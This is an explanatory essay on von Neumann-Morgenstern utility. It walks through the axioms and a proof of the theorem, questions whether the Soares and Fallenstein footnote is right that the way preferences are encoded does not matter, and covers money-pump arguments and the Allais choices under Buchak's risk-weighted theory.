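# Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and the encoding of decision procedures

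## The assumption and the questions it raises

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person but possibly anything that can deliberate and act, should choose among its options. The orthodox view is that an agent unsure of the results should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which is roughly the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this view its most famous support. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there are numbers for the possible results such that the agent ranks gambles exactly as if it were averaging those numbers, weighted by probability. Economists and philosophers call the numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities.

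Writers on decision theory often assume utilities of this kind and move on to other questions. In a footnote to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask the reader to assume VNM preferences "for simplicity", meaning "preferences describable by some utility function". They add that the problems of decision theory "arise regardless of how preferences are encoded". The footnote contains no argument for this large claim.

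### The task behind the footnote

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley institute that studies how to make very capable artificial systems safe. MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2014), lists it as the second of six reports on the institute's research agenda. The report is about what it means to make a good decision. Soares and Fallenstein want to define precisely a process that takes a description of an environment and of one agent inside it, and returns the best act available to that agent. Nobody could run such a process, but it would serve as a definition against which to judge the rougher methods that real decision-makers use.

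Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use chess to explain why an ideal solution is useful even if no machine can carry it out. Before anyone could design a practical chess program, they argue, people needed a formal test for checkmate and a description of the game as a branching tree of moves that a program can search by backtracking. No machine can build the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to say why any particular shortcut should be expected to find good moves. They credit Claude Shannon with this idealised solution, in 1950, and hope to do for decisions in general what he did for chess.

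One recipe for making a decision is to list the acts, work out the expected utility of each, and pick the act with the highest. Soares and Fallenstein find this recipe incomplete because it presupposes a list of acts, a set of preferences, and an account of what would happen if the agent performed each act. They take the list of acts as given, and the footnote lets them do the same with the preferences. Their remaining effort goes into the question of what "would happen", which they regard as unsolved.

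The footnote matters to the argument. If the difficulties came from assuming a utility function, and disappeared for agents with other kinds of preferences, the report would be wrong about their source.

### Preferences, lotteries and numbers

A traveller has a week off and can spend it in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff (the destinations come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, 2015, revised 2025). A week in Bangkok is an *outcome*, a way things may turn out, described in enough detail to include whatever she cares about. Her *preference relation* is her ranking of the options in pairs. A ≼ B means that she finds B at least as good as A. If only A ≼ B holds, she prefers B; if B ≼ A holds too, she is indifferent. She likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

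A *utility function* represents the ranking by assigning a number to each outcome so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. With finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the traveller can compare every pair and her comparisons are transitive (if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C). The numbers 1, 2 and 3 will do for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and so will −8, 0 and 100. Numbers used in this way are *ordinal*, which means that only their order is meaningful.

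Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that utility could only rank options. They argued that people's choices were the only secure evidence about utility, and that choosing tea over coffee shows which someone likes better but not by how much. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains why this was a serious threat to expected utility. Averages depend on the gaps between numbers, so if the gaps are arbitrary, any advice based on averages is arbitrary too.

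To see the threat at work, the traveller needs a riskier option. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a ticket that sends her to Amsterdam if a fair coin lands heads and to Cardiff if it lands tails. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, after multiplying each by its probability:

EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

Here are three ways of numbering the destinations, all of which respect her order.

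| Numbering | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Coin-toss ticket | Higher of Bangkok and the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | Bangkok |
| v | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Bangkok |
| w | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | the ticket |

The functions u and w represent her ranking of the three cities equally well, but only one of them gives the ticket a higher expected utility than Bangkok. If her preferences consisted only of that ranking, there would be no fact about whether the ticket has a higher expected utility than Bangkok.

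The numberings u and v, on the other hand, always rank lotteries in the same order. Each number in v is four times the number in u, plus one. Since the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, the expected utility of every lottery under v is also four times its expected utility under u, plus one, which leaves the order unchanged. The same is true of multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant. Numbers that can vary only in these two ways are *cardinal* (more exactly, they form an interval scale), and ratios of differences between them are meaningful. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff under both u and v, but only a third of it under w.

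Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is measured on the same kind of scale as temperature. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice 10 degrees, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But two equal steps in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit. The zero and the unit are conventions, and fixing them determines the rest of the scale.

To settle whether u or w is right about the traveller, we can ask her about lotteries, as Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed later. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and otherwise Amsterdam, and we adjust the probability until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in utility, as in u and v. If it happens at one quarter,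 w is right.

This method of measurement assumes that she values lotteries by their expected utility, which seems to be the point in dispute. Von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed this worry by stating conditions on the preferences themselves, now known as the VNM axioms, under which the method is guaranteed to work.

The resulting numbers mean less than the everyday word "utility" suggests. A week in Cardiff has no absolute utility, and the numbers can't be compared between people. Two travellers may rank every lottery the same way even though one would be delighted by a week in Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

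The footnote's gloss on VNM preferences is loose. Taken literally, "preferences describable by some utility function" fits anyone with an orderly ranking of outcomes, since an ordinal utility function can describe that ranking. VNM preferences must also rank lotteries in a way that expected utility can describe. One of the formal procedures that Soares and Fallenstein discuss illustrates the difference. It works down a list of outcomes from best to worst, looking for an act that provably leads to each. It uses only the order of the outcomes and never takes an average. Expected utility becomes relevant when the environment contains chance.

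### Encoding the preferences and encoding the procedure

A *decision procedure* is the process that takes a decision problem and returns an act. It is distinct from the preferences it serves. One traveller might keep her utilities in a spreadsheet and compute an average for every ticket. Another might recall the answer from a long memorised list of verdicts on each pair of tickets. If the verdicts match the averages, the two will always book the same flights. Two travellers could also use identical spreadsheets with different numbers in them and end up in different cities. In the chess example, the test for checkmate belongs with the preferences, because it defines what counts as winning, and the search through the tree belongs with the procedure.

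Preferences and decision procedures each have an encoding. For preferences, it is the form in which someone states or stores them, such as a utility function, a ranking, a set of several utility functions or a list of goals. For a procedure, it is the algorithm or mechanism that carries it out. The footnote is only about preferences, but elsewhere in the same report Soares and Fallenstein treat the encoding of the procedure as an open problem. Their favoured approach requires a reasoner to recognise when another agent is running the same algorithm as itself, and they ask whether it could still do so if the other agent's program were written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. They offer no general answer, and remark that finding every copy of an algorithm in the world is "no easy feat".

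Even for preferences alone, "regardless of how preferences are encoded" can mean two things. It could cover only changes of encoding that lose no information, such as replacing u with v, which is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The claim would then be true but trivial. It could also cover changes that lose information, such as replacing u with a bare ranking of the three cities, and preferences that no utility function can represent. For example, a traveller might be unable to compare Bangkok with Cardiff, yet not be indifferent between them. Assigning a single number to each city can't describe her preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. The words "for simplicity" suggest that Soares and Fallenstein mean the stronger claim. They present VNM preferences as a convenient assumption that could be dropped, which is true only if the problems also arise for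 agents without such preferences.

The claim's scope is also uncertain. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein published a shorter conference paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, which MIRI's *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015) describes as a compressed version of some material from an earlier report. The paper repeats the footnote with one change, saying that "the problems discussed in this paper" arise regardless of encoding. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, because some problems of decision theory plainly do concern the shape of an agent's preferences. One is whether a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options, which nobody can ask about an agent while assuming that it has a utility function. The change needn't be a retreat, since the longer report now carries a notice that mentions the conference paper and still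 keeps the broader wording, but the narrower version is the fairer one to test.

### What the claim leaves open

One question is whether an ideal agent must have VNM preferences. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the idea that it covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. If any of these challenges succeeds, the footnote's assumption describes only a special case, and much then depends on whether that case is representative.

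Another question is whether we can infer anything about how an agent decides from its having such preferences. The VNM theorem is about lotteries, which come with stated probabilities, unlike most acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer wondering whether to try for a dangerous summit. She may have excellent weather statistics for the region and still have to judge how far they apply to this mountain on this day. The entry therefore holds that the theorem does not yet amount to a decision theory. The agent also needs a way to match each act to a lottery, and preferences over lotteries don't obviously provide one.

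Scholars also disagree about what a preference is. Many economists identify it with a disposition to choose, whereas most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak writes that the field took its present shape when two inquiries came together, one into how people ought to act and one into what their actions reveal about their minds. The core theorems connect preferences to mathematical functions, and she notes that both the parts of these theorems and their bearing on rationality can be interpreted in several ways. One open question is whether a utility function is a component of the agent or only a summary of its preferences.

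The puzzles belong to a family named after Newcomb's problem. In one, an agent must either cooperate with an exact copy of itself or betray it, knowing that the copy will make the same choice. In another, a blackmailer who can predict the agent's behavior makes a threat only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Soares and Fallenstein state the stakes in utilities or in dollars. We can test their claim by replacing those numbers with something else, such as a bare ranking or preferences with gaps, and seeing whether the agent is still in difficulty.

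Finally, encoding might matter only in some circumstances. The two travellers who always book the same flights are interchangeable to the airline, but may not be to someone who can look inside the spreadsheet. The blackmailer in the puzzle has read the agent's source code, and what he can work out from it may depend on how the programmers wrote it.

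## The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, step by step

### From doubts about utility to the 1947 proof

In the 1930s and 1940s economists rewrote their subject in terms of preferences and seemed to have got rid of numerical utility for good. Quiggin (2002) points out in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern brought it back almost at once. Von Neumann had rediscovered Ramsey's idea of measuring utility through choices among gambles, and he published a simpler version.

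That version appeared in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), a book about games that von Neumann and Morgenstern intended as an approach to economics. A player whose opponent may be choosing at random faces a lottery, so a theory of games needs payoffs that can meaningfully be averaged. The 1944 edition gave axioms for preferences over lotteries but omitted the proof that they lead to such payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added the proof in the 1947 second edition.

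Early supporters of the theory included Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage and Jacob Marschak. Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic (Moscati, 2016, *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*). Expected utility nevertheless dominated the economics of individual choice under risk from the early 1950s.

### The four axioms

Suppose the traveller must now choose among Rome, Oslo and staying home. She likes Rome best and home least. The axioms concern her preferences over lotteries, written L, M and N. An outcome she gets for certain also counts as a lottery. As before, L ≼ M means she finds M at least as good as L, L ≺ M means she prefers M to L, and L ~ M means she is indifferent between them. The *mixture* pL + (1 − p)N gives her L with probability p and N otherwise.

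A mixture of lotteries is also a lottery. If a coin toss decides whether she gets home for certain or a ticket with a 60% chance of Oslo and a 40% chance of home, she has a 30% chance of Oslo. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a separate condition, called Reduction, which says that an agent should care only about these final probabilities. Someone who prefers two draws to one because they enjoy the extra suspense would violate it. If a lottery is defined as a list of outcomes with their probabilities, the condition holds automatically, because two draws and a single draw with the same final probabilities count as the same lottery.

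*Completeness* requires that she can compare any two lotteries:

L ≼ M or M ≼ L (or both).

If someone offers her a choice between Oslo for certain and a coin toss between Rome and home, she may prefer either one or be indifferent, but she can't find them impossible to compare.

*Transitivity* is the condition that her comparisons fit together:

if L ≼ M and M ≼ N, then L ≼ N.

In an exercise from the same textbook, a man named Maurice appears to break this rule. He would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home because he thinks staying home is cowardly. No assignment of numbers to the three options can represent a cycle of preferences like this.

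*Continuity* connects preferences with small changes in probability. If L ≺ M ≺ N, there must be probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pN + (1 − p)L ≺ M ≺ qN + (1 − q)L.

Suppose a ticket gives the traveller some chance of Rome and otherwise leaves her at home. Continuity requires that she prefer Oslo to the ticket if the chance of Rome is low enough, and prefer the ticket if the chance is high enough but still short of certain. If she refused to exchange Oslo for any ticket with even the slightest risk of staying home, she would violate continuity, even if she preferred Rome to Oslo. The axiom therefore excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

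*Independence*, the most controversial of the four, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change their order. For every N, and every p greater than 0 and at most 1,

L ≼ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≼ pM + (1 − p)N.

Two tickets each give the traveller a 40% chance of staying home and a 60% chance of a trip, to Rome with one ticket and to Oslo with the other. Since the tickets differ only in destination and she prefers Rome to Oslo, she must also prefer the Rome ticket.

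The usual defence of independence is that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right shoe, so valuing goods separately is a mistake when a person will own them together. But the traveller will never have both the trip and the evening at home, so it is hard to see how the possibility of one could make the other better or worse.

Independence needs the "if and only if". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states only the half that runs from the original lotteries to the mixtures, which is slightly too weak. Suppose Rome and home are the only outcomes, and an agent cares only whether she has some chance of Rome. She is indifferent between a 1% chance and a certainty, and prefers either to no chance at all. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity trivially because she never ranks three lotteries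 in strict order. They also satisfy the weaker half of independence. Yet no utility function fits them, since any function that put Rome above home would give a certainty of Rome a higher expected utility than a 1% chance. The other half of the axiom rules out these preferences. She is indifferent between Rome and a coin toss between Rome and home. Rome is an even mixture of Rome with Rome, and the coin toss is an even mixture of home with Rome, so independence requires her to be indifferent between Rome and home, which she isn't.

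Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated this axiom. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) explains how their theorem could still be correct. In their book, a utility is in effect a class of lotteries that the agent finds equally good. They assumed that such classes can be mixed in the same way as lotteries, which makes sense only if the result doesn't depend on which member of a class goes into the mixture. If the traveller finds Oslo exactly as good as a 70% chance of Rome, then a coin toss between Oslo and home must be exactly as good as a coin toss between the 70% chance of Rome and home. Their setup therefore implicitly assumed independence for the case of indifference.

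Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with physical quantities such as mass. Replacing one part of an object with another of equal mass leaves the object's total mass unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker point out that experiments have established this beyond dispute for mass, but have not done so for the corresponding condition on lotteries.

Marschak and John Nash were the first to publish the independence condition, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed that it was new. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) argue from letters and personal communications that Nash probably found the condition on his own, while Marschak's paper grew out of discussions with several people at the Cowles Commission, an institute for economic research. Norman Dalkey had worked out in 1949 where the condition is implicit in the book, but the explanation became widely known only after Edmond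 Malinvaud published it in 1952.

Samuelson gave up his opposition in 1950, during an exchange with Savage, who persuaded him that the condition was attractive as a norm. Savage and Friedman had claimed in 1948 that a weaker condition would be enough for the theorem, but in the same exchange Samuelson convinced Savage that it requires the full-strength version.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. If an agent's preferences over all lotteries satisfy the four axioms, then there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for all lotteries L and M,

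L ≼ M if and only if EU(L) ≤ EU(M).

Conversely, if such a function exists, the preferences satisfy the axioms. If the expected values of another function v represent the same preferences, then v = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b, so the function is unique except for its zero and unit.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, advising someone to rank lotteries by expected utility is the same as advising them to satisfy the axioms. Anyone who thinks rational agents may depart from expected utility must therefore reject at least one axiom.

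The converse is the easier direction. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Her preferences are complete and transitive because the order of the real numbers is. The other two axioms follow from the fact that the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts:

EU(pL + (1 − p)N) = p·EU(L) + (1 − p)·EU(N).

When we compare the expected utilities of pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N, the N term cancels. Dividing by p leaves the comparison between L and M, so independence holds. For continuity, suppose L ≺ M ≺ N. As p approaches 1, the expected utility of pN + (1 − p)L approaches that of N, so it exceeds that of M for some p below 1. As p approaches 0, it approaches that of L, so it falls below that of M for some p above 0.

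The other direction starts with preferences and constructs the numbers from them. It begins with a best outcome B and a worst outcome W, which exist because the list of outcomes is finite and the preferences are complete and transitive. If the agent is indifferent between B and W, she is indifferent between all the outcomes, and independence extends her indifference to all lotteries. Giving every outcome the utility 0 then represents her preferences. The rest of the proof assumes she prefers B to W.

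Let T(p) be the ticket that gives B with probability p and otherwise W. For the traveller, this is a chance p of Rome, otherwise home. The proof uses the fact that she prefers the ticket with the higher chance of B, which follows from independence. Since W ≺ B, mixing each of them with W gives W ≺ T(p) for any p above 0. Now take a smaller chance q. The ticket T(q) is a mixture of T(p) and W, with weight q/p on T(p). Since she prefers T(p) to W, replacing the W in this mixture with T(p) gives a mixture she prefers, again by independence. The new mixture combines T(p) with itself, so it equals T(p), and therefore T(q) ≺ T(p).

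Next, take any outcome x between the best and the worst, such as Oslo, and raise p gradually from 0 to 1. At first the ticket is worse than Oslo, and by the end it is better. Let s be the upper limit of the chances at which it is worse. There are three possibilities:

- If T(s) were worse than Oslo, continuity would give a mixture of T(s) and Rome that is still worse than Oslo. This mixture is a ticket with a chance of Rome higher than s, which contradicts the choice of s.
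- If T(s) were better than Oslo, continuity would give a mixture of T(s) and home that is still better than Oslo. The tickets would then have stopped being worse at some chance below s, which is again a contradiction.
- By completeness, the only remaining possibility is that she is indifferent between Oslo and T(s).

There is only one such chance, since she likes any ticket with a higher chance of Rome more and any ticket with a lower chance less. We define u(x) as this chance, so the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If the traveller's chance for Oslo is 0.7, then u(Rome) = 1, u(Oslo) = 0.7 and u(home) = 0.

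It remains to show that these numbers predict her preferences over every lottery, including the ones that played no part in measuring them. Take a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. She is indifferent between x₁ and the ticket T(u(x₁)), so by independence we can put the ticket in place of x₁ without making the lottery better or worse. We do the same for the other outcomes one at a time, and by transitivity the final lottery is as good as the original. The only outcomes left in it are B and W. The total chance of B is

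p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …,

which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery L is therefore exactly as good to her as the ticket T(EU(L)). Since she prefers tickets with higher chances of B, she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, as the theorem requires.

Suppose the traveller now has to choose between two tickets. The first gives her a 50% chance of Rome, the second gives her a 60% chance of Oslo, and with either she otherwise stays home. She finds Oslo exactly as good as a 70% chance of Rome, otherwise home. Replacing Oslo with that gamble turns the second ticket into a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of Rome, so she must prefer the first. The same method handles lotteries with more outcomes. A ticket with a 50% chance of Rome, a 30% chance of Oslo and a 20% chance of home is as good as a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 71% chance of Rome. This makes it slightly better than Oslo for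 certain, which is as good as a 70% chance.

### Other numbers for the same preferences

The uniqueness clause has a short proof. Suppose the expected values of some other function v also represent the traveller's preferences. She is indifferent between x and a ticket with chance u(x) of the best outcome, so v must give the two the same value:

v(x) = u(x)·v(B) + (1 − u(x))·v(W) = (v(B) − v(W))·u(x) + v(W).

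This has the form au + b, with a = v(B) − v(W) and b = v(W). Since she prefers B to W, a is positive. If an agent is indifferent between everything, u and v are both constant and differ only by an added constant.

Here are four lotteries under the traveller's utilities, under a rescaled version and under their squares.

| Lottery | u | 10u + 5 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of Rome or home | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
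| 60% chance of Oslo, otherwise home | 0.42 | 9.2 | 0.294 |
| Oslo for certain | 0.7 | 12 | 0.49 |
| 60% chance of Rome, otherwise home | 0.6 | 11 | 0.6 |

Under 10u + 5, Rome has utility 15, Oslo 12 and home 5. Every entry in the 10u + 5 column is ten times the entry in the u column, plus five, so the four lotteries keep their order.

Squaring the utilities changes Oslo's from 0.7 to 0.49 and leaves Rome's at 1 and home's at 0. The three outcomes keep their order, and the even chance of Rome still ranks above the 60% chance of Oslo. But a 60% chance of Rome now ranks above a certain trip to Oslo, although the traveller prefers Oslo. The squared utilities describe someone more willing to gamble, who would exchange Oslo for any chance of Rome above 49%.

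It matters whether the squaring comes before or after the averaging. If we average the traveller's original utilities first and then square the results, the lotteries stay in the same order, because squaring preserves the order of positive numbers. So 0.25 and 0.1764 give the same ranking of the even chance of Rome and the 60% chance of Oslo as 0.5 and 0.42. The uniqueness clause covers only functions on outcomes whose *averages* represent the preferences, so it doesn't rule out other formulas that produce the same ranking of lotteries.

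### A machine-checked version

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that checks that each line of a proof follows from what came before. Li's set of outcomes is finite, and a lottery is a function that assigns each outcome a non-negative number, with the numbers summing to 1. The formalisation covers the existence and uniqueness of the utility function, and the existence proof uses the best and worst outcomes, as described above. Li splits independence into one condition for strict preference and another for indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the usual "if and only if" version. For the converse direction, Li presents code proving that preferences ranked by expected utility satisfy independence.

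Li's continuity axiom, however, contains a slip. The usual axiom applies to three lotteries, each strictly better than the last. Li requires only that the best be strictly better than the worst, so the middle lottery may be as good as the best, or even identical to it. If the best and middle lotteries are both Rome for certain and the worst is home, Li's axiom implies that the traveller prefers some mixture of Rome and home to Rome. But independence implies that she prefers Rome to every such mixture. So nobody who prefers one lottery to another can satisfy all of Li's axioms, and the existence theorem as printed applies only to agents who are indifferent between all lotteries.

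This doesn't cast doubt on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, whose ordinary proof uses the correct axiom. Requiring strict preference at both steps would repair Li's version, though the proofs that rely on continuity would then have to treat the best and worst outcomes separately. A proof assistant can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the axioms it is given, but not that those axioms are the intended ones.

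Li also proposes applications to artificial intelligence, but these are less complete than the theorem. The function that should extract a utility function from an agent's preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. Li's code also covers reward models, which are utility functions that a machine learns from people's choices, but Li assumes rather than proves that the preferences implied by a suitable model are complete and transitive.

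### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves out

The theorem takes a set of outcomes as given. The proof above assumes the set is finite, because an infinite set may have no best or worst outcome to anchor the scale. In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a more general version that doesn't need these anchors.

The probabilities are given as well, as objective chances, whereas a theorem that Savage proved later derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences.

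Finally, the agent must have preferences over all possible lotteries, including countless ones that nobody would ever offer. Measuring utility requires far fewer preferences. With three outcomes, one point of indifference fixes the traveller's whole utility function, and each additional outcome requires one more. But the axioms hold only if all her other preferences are consistent with those few, and no finite number of questions could confirm that they are.

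The theorem gives us numbers that summarise her preferences, but they don't measure how strongly she feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average prize is 10,000 ducats. It makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 for the ticket, but not for a pauper. Bernoulli's explanation is that an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can describe the pauper's refusal by rising less steeply as the sums grow. But it would have the same shape if every ducat gave him as much pleasure as the one before and he simply disliked risk. Preferences over lotteries combine these two influences, and the theorem provides no way to separate them. Fishburn and Wakker mention a long discussion about whether von Neumann-Morgenstern utility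 is the measure of strength of preference that economists had been looking for, or a new kind of utility.

The uniqueness clause also explains why the numbers can't be compared between people. Suppose Alice has utilities of 1 for Rome and 0 for Oslo, while Bob has 0 for Rome and 0.5 for Oslo. The sum of their utilities is greater if they both go to Rome. If we multiply Bob's numbers by ten, which doesn't change his preferences, the sum is greater if they both go to Oslo. To decide which sum is right, we would need a way to match their scales, which their preferences can't provide.

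The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent thinks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". *What are axiomatizations good for?* describes such theorems as linking a decision rule, which uses theoretical concepts, to conditions on data that are presumably observable. Here the data are preferences, and utility is a theoretical concept that we derive from them. The same function therefore describes the traveller with the spreadsheet and the one with the memorised list.

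## Whether an ideal agent must satisfy the axioms

The VNM theorem describes agents who satisfy four axioms, but it does not give a reason to satisfy them. The usual argument for satisfying them is that agents who violate an axiom will, in some series of choices, end up worse off by their own standards.

### Money pumps

Maurice, the traveller with a cycle of preferences, prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. Suppose he holds a ticket to the mountains. He pays a dealer a penny to exchange it for a trip to Rome, another penny to stay home instead, and a third to go to the mountains after all. He is back where he started, three pence poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. This arrangement is called a *money pump*.

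As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, this pump works only on someone who ignores the later offers. If Maurice knows about all three offers, he can reason backwards from the last. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means going to the mountains with three pence less. He prefers going to Rome with one penny less, so he would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore means going to Rome with one penny less, which he prefers to the mountains, so he pays the penny and makes no further trades.

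A different sequence catches him even if he sees it coming. This time he starts at home. The dealer will offer him Rome in exchange and, if he refuses, the mountains. Before any of this, Maurice may pay a penny to call the whole thing off. He reasons as follows:

- At the last offer, he would exchange home for the mountains.
- At the offer before it, he would therefore be choosing between Rome and the mountains, and would take Rome.
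- At the start, he is therefore choosing between Rome and staying home less a penny, so he pays the penny.

He could have stayed home for free by refusing both offers. He followed a dominated plan, because another plan was certain to give him something he prefers.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers such arguments for all four axioms. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts online as EJT, points out that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so these three arguments fail if the argument for completeness fails.

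Continuity seems the hardest axiom to defend by arguing that agents who violate it can be exploited. Consider someone who ranks lotteries by her chance of survival and uses money only to break ties. She violates continuity, since no sum could make up for the slightest extra risk of death. But her preferences satisfy the other three axioms, so she can choose the best plan at the start and will never have a reason to abandon it. A dealer therefore can't exploit her, even though describing how she values a lottery takes two numbers rather than one.

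Some writers use money pumps to predict how agents will behave, as well as to judge them. Levine (2026) argues in *Math for AI Safety* that agents with cyclic preferences lose resources by trading in circles, so competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way. This is plausible for crude errors, but an inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage only if somebody finds and exploits it, and an agent that plans ahead may avoid the loss without changing its preferences. Levine also notes that exact maximisation would require unlimited computation. Calculation uses up real competitors' resources, so the survivors may well be agents that leave some options uncompared.

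### Independence and the Allais choices

An urn contains 80 red balls, 19 green balls and 1 blue ball. Someone draws a ball, and its colour determines the prize. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses four lotteries based on this urn to present a problem that the economist Allais raised in 1953.

| Lottery | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
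| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. With A or B they will probably get nothing, so they may as well try for the larger prize. C guarantees £1,000, and they don't want to put that at risk.

No utility function for money fits both preferences. If C has a higher expected utility than D, then

u(1000) > 0.8·u(1000) + 0.19·u(1200) + 0.01·u(0),

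and subtracting 0.8·u(1000) from both sides gives

0.2·u(1000) > 0.19·u(1200) + 0.01·u(0).

If B has a higher expected utility than A, then

0.81·u(0) + 0.19·u(1200) > 0.8·u(0) + 0.2·u(1000),

and subtracting 0.8·u(0) from both sides gives the opposite inequality:

0.19·u(1200) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.2·u(1000).

Bernoulli's point that extra money is worth less to the rich is no help here, because the contradiction follows whatever the three utilities are.

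The preferences violate independence. A and B pay the same if the ball is red, and so do C and D. If it isn't red, A and C both pay £1,000, while B and D both give a 95% chance of £1,200. The two choices differ only in the prize for a red ball, and independence requires the agent to ignore that prize because, in each choice, it is the same whichever lottery she picks.

Buchak defends people who choose this way in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Expected utility theory lets an agent decide for herself how much she values each outcome, but it dictates how she must weigh a gamble's worst results against its best. Buchak argues that this too should be up to the agent. Someone who takes a gamble once gets one of its outcomes and never the average, and reasonable people can differ about how far a chance of doing better makes up for a risk of doing worse. Her formula starts with the worst outcome,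 x₁, and adds each possible improvement in turn, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂)·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(chance of at least x₃)·(u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives little weight to unlikely improvements. Suppose she also values every pound equally. Then A is worth 0.2² × 1,000 = 40, and B is worth 0.19² × 1,200 = 43.3. C is worth 1,000, and D is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200 = 987.3. She prefers B to A and C to D, as many people do.

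Critics reply that she can be led into a dominated plan. Suppose she holds C, which pays £1,000 whatever happens. If the ball isn't red, a dealer will offer to exchange her £1,000 for a 95% chance of £1,200. She would accept, since the gamble is then worth 0.95² × 1,200 = 1,083 to her. Before the draw, she can foresee that she would accept, so leaving the offer open amounts to choosing D, which is worth 987.3. She would therefore pay £5 in advance to have the dealer withdraw the offer, and end up with £995. Yet she could have had £1,000 for certain by leaving the offer open and refusing it.

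Her obvious defence is to decide at the start to refuse the offer, and then refuse it. Her critics must say that this is irrational, on the grounds that a rational agent considers only what is still possible. Once the ball has turned out not to be red, her earlier plan no longer matters on their view, and she prefers the gamble. The argument for independence thus needs a further premise, that the past should affect a choice only through the options it leaves available. Buchak's agent has a reason to reject this premise, because she cares about the structure of the whole gamble, including the parts that did not happen.

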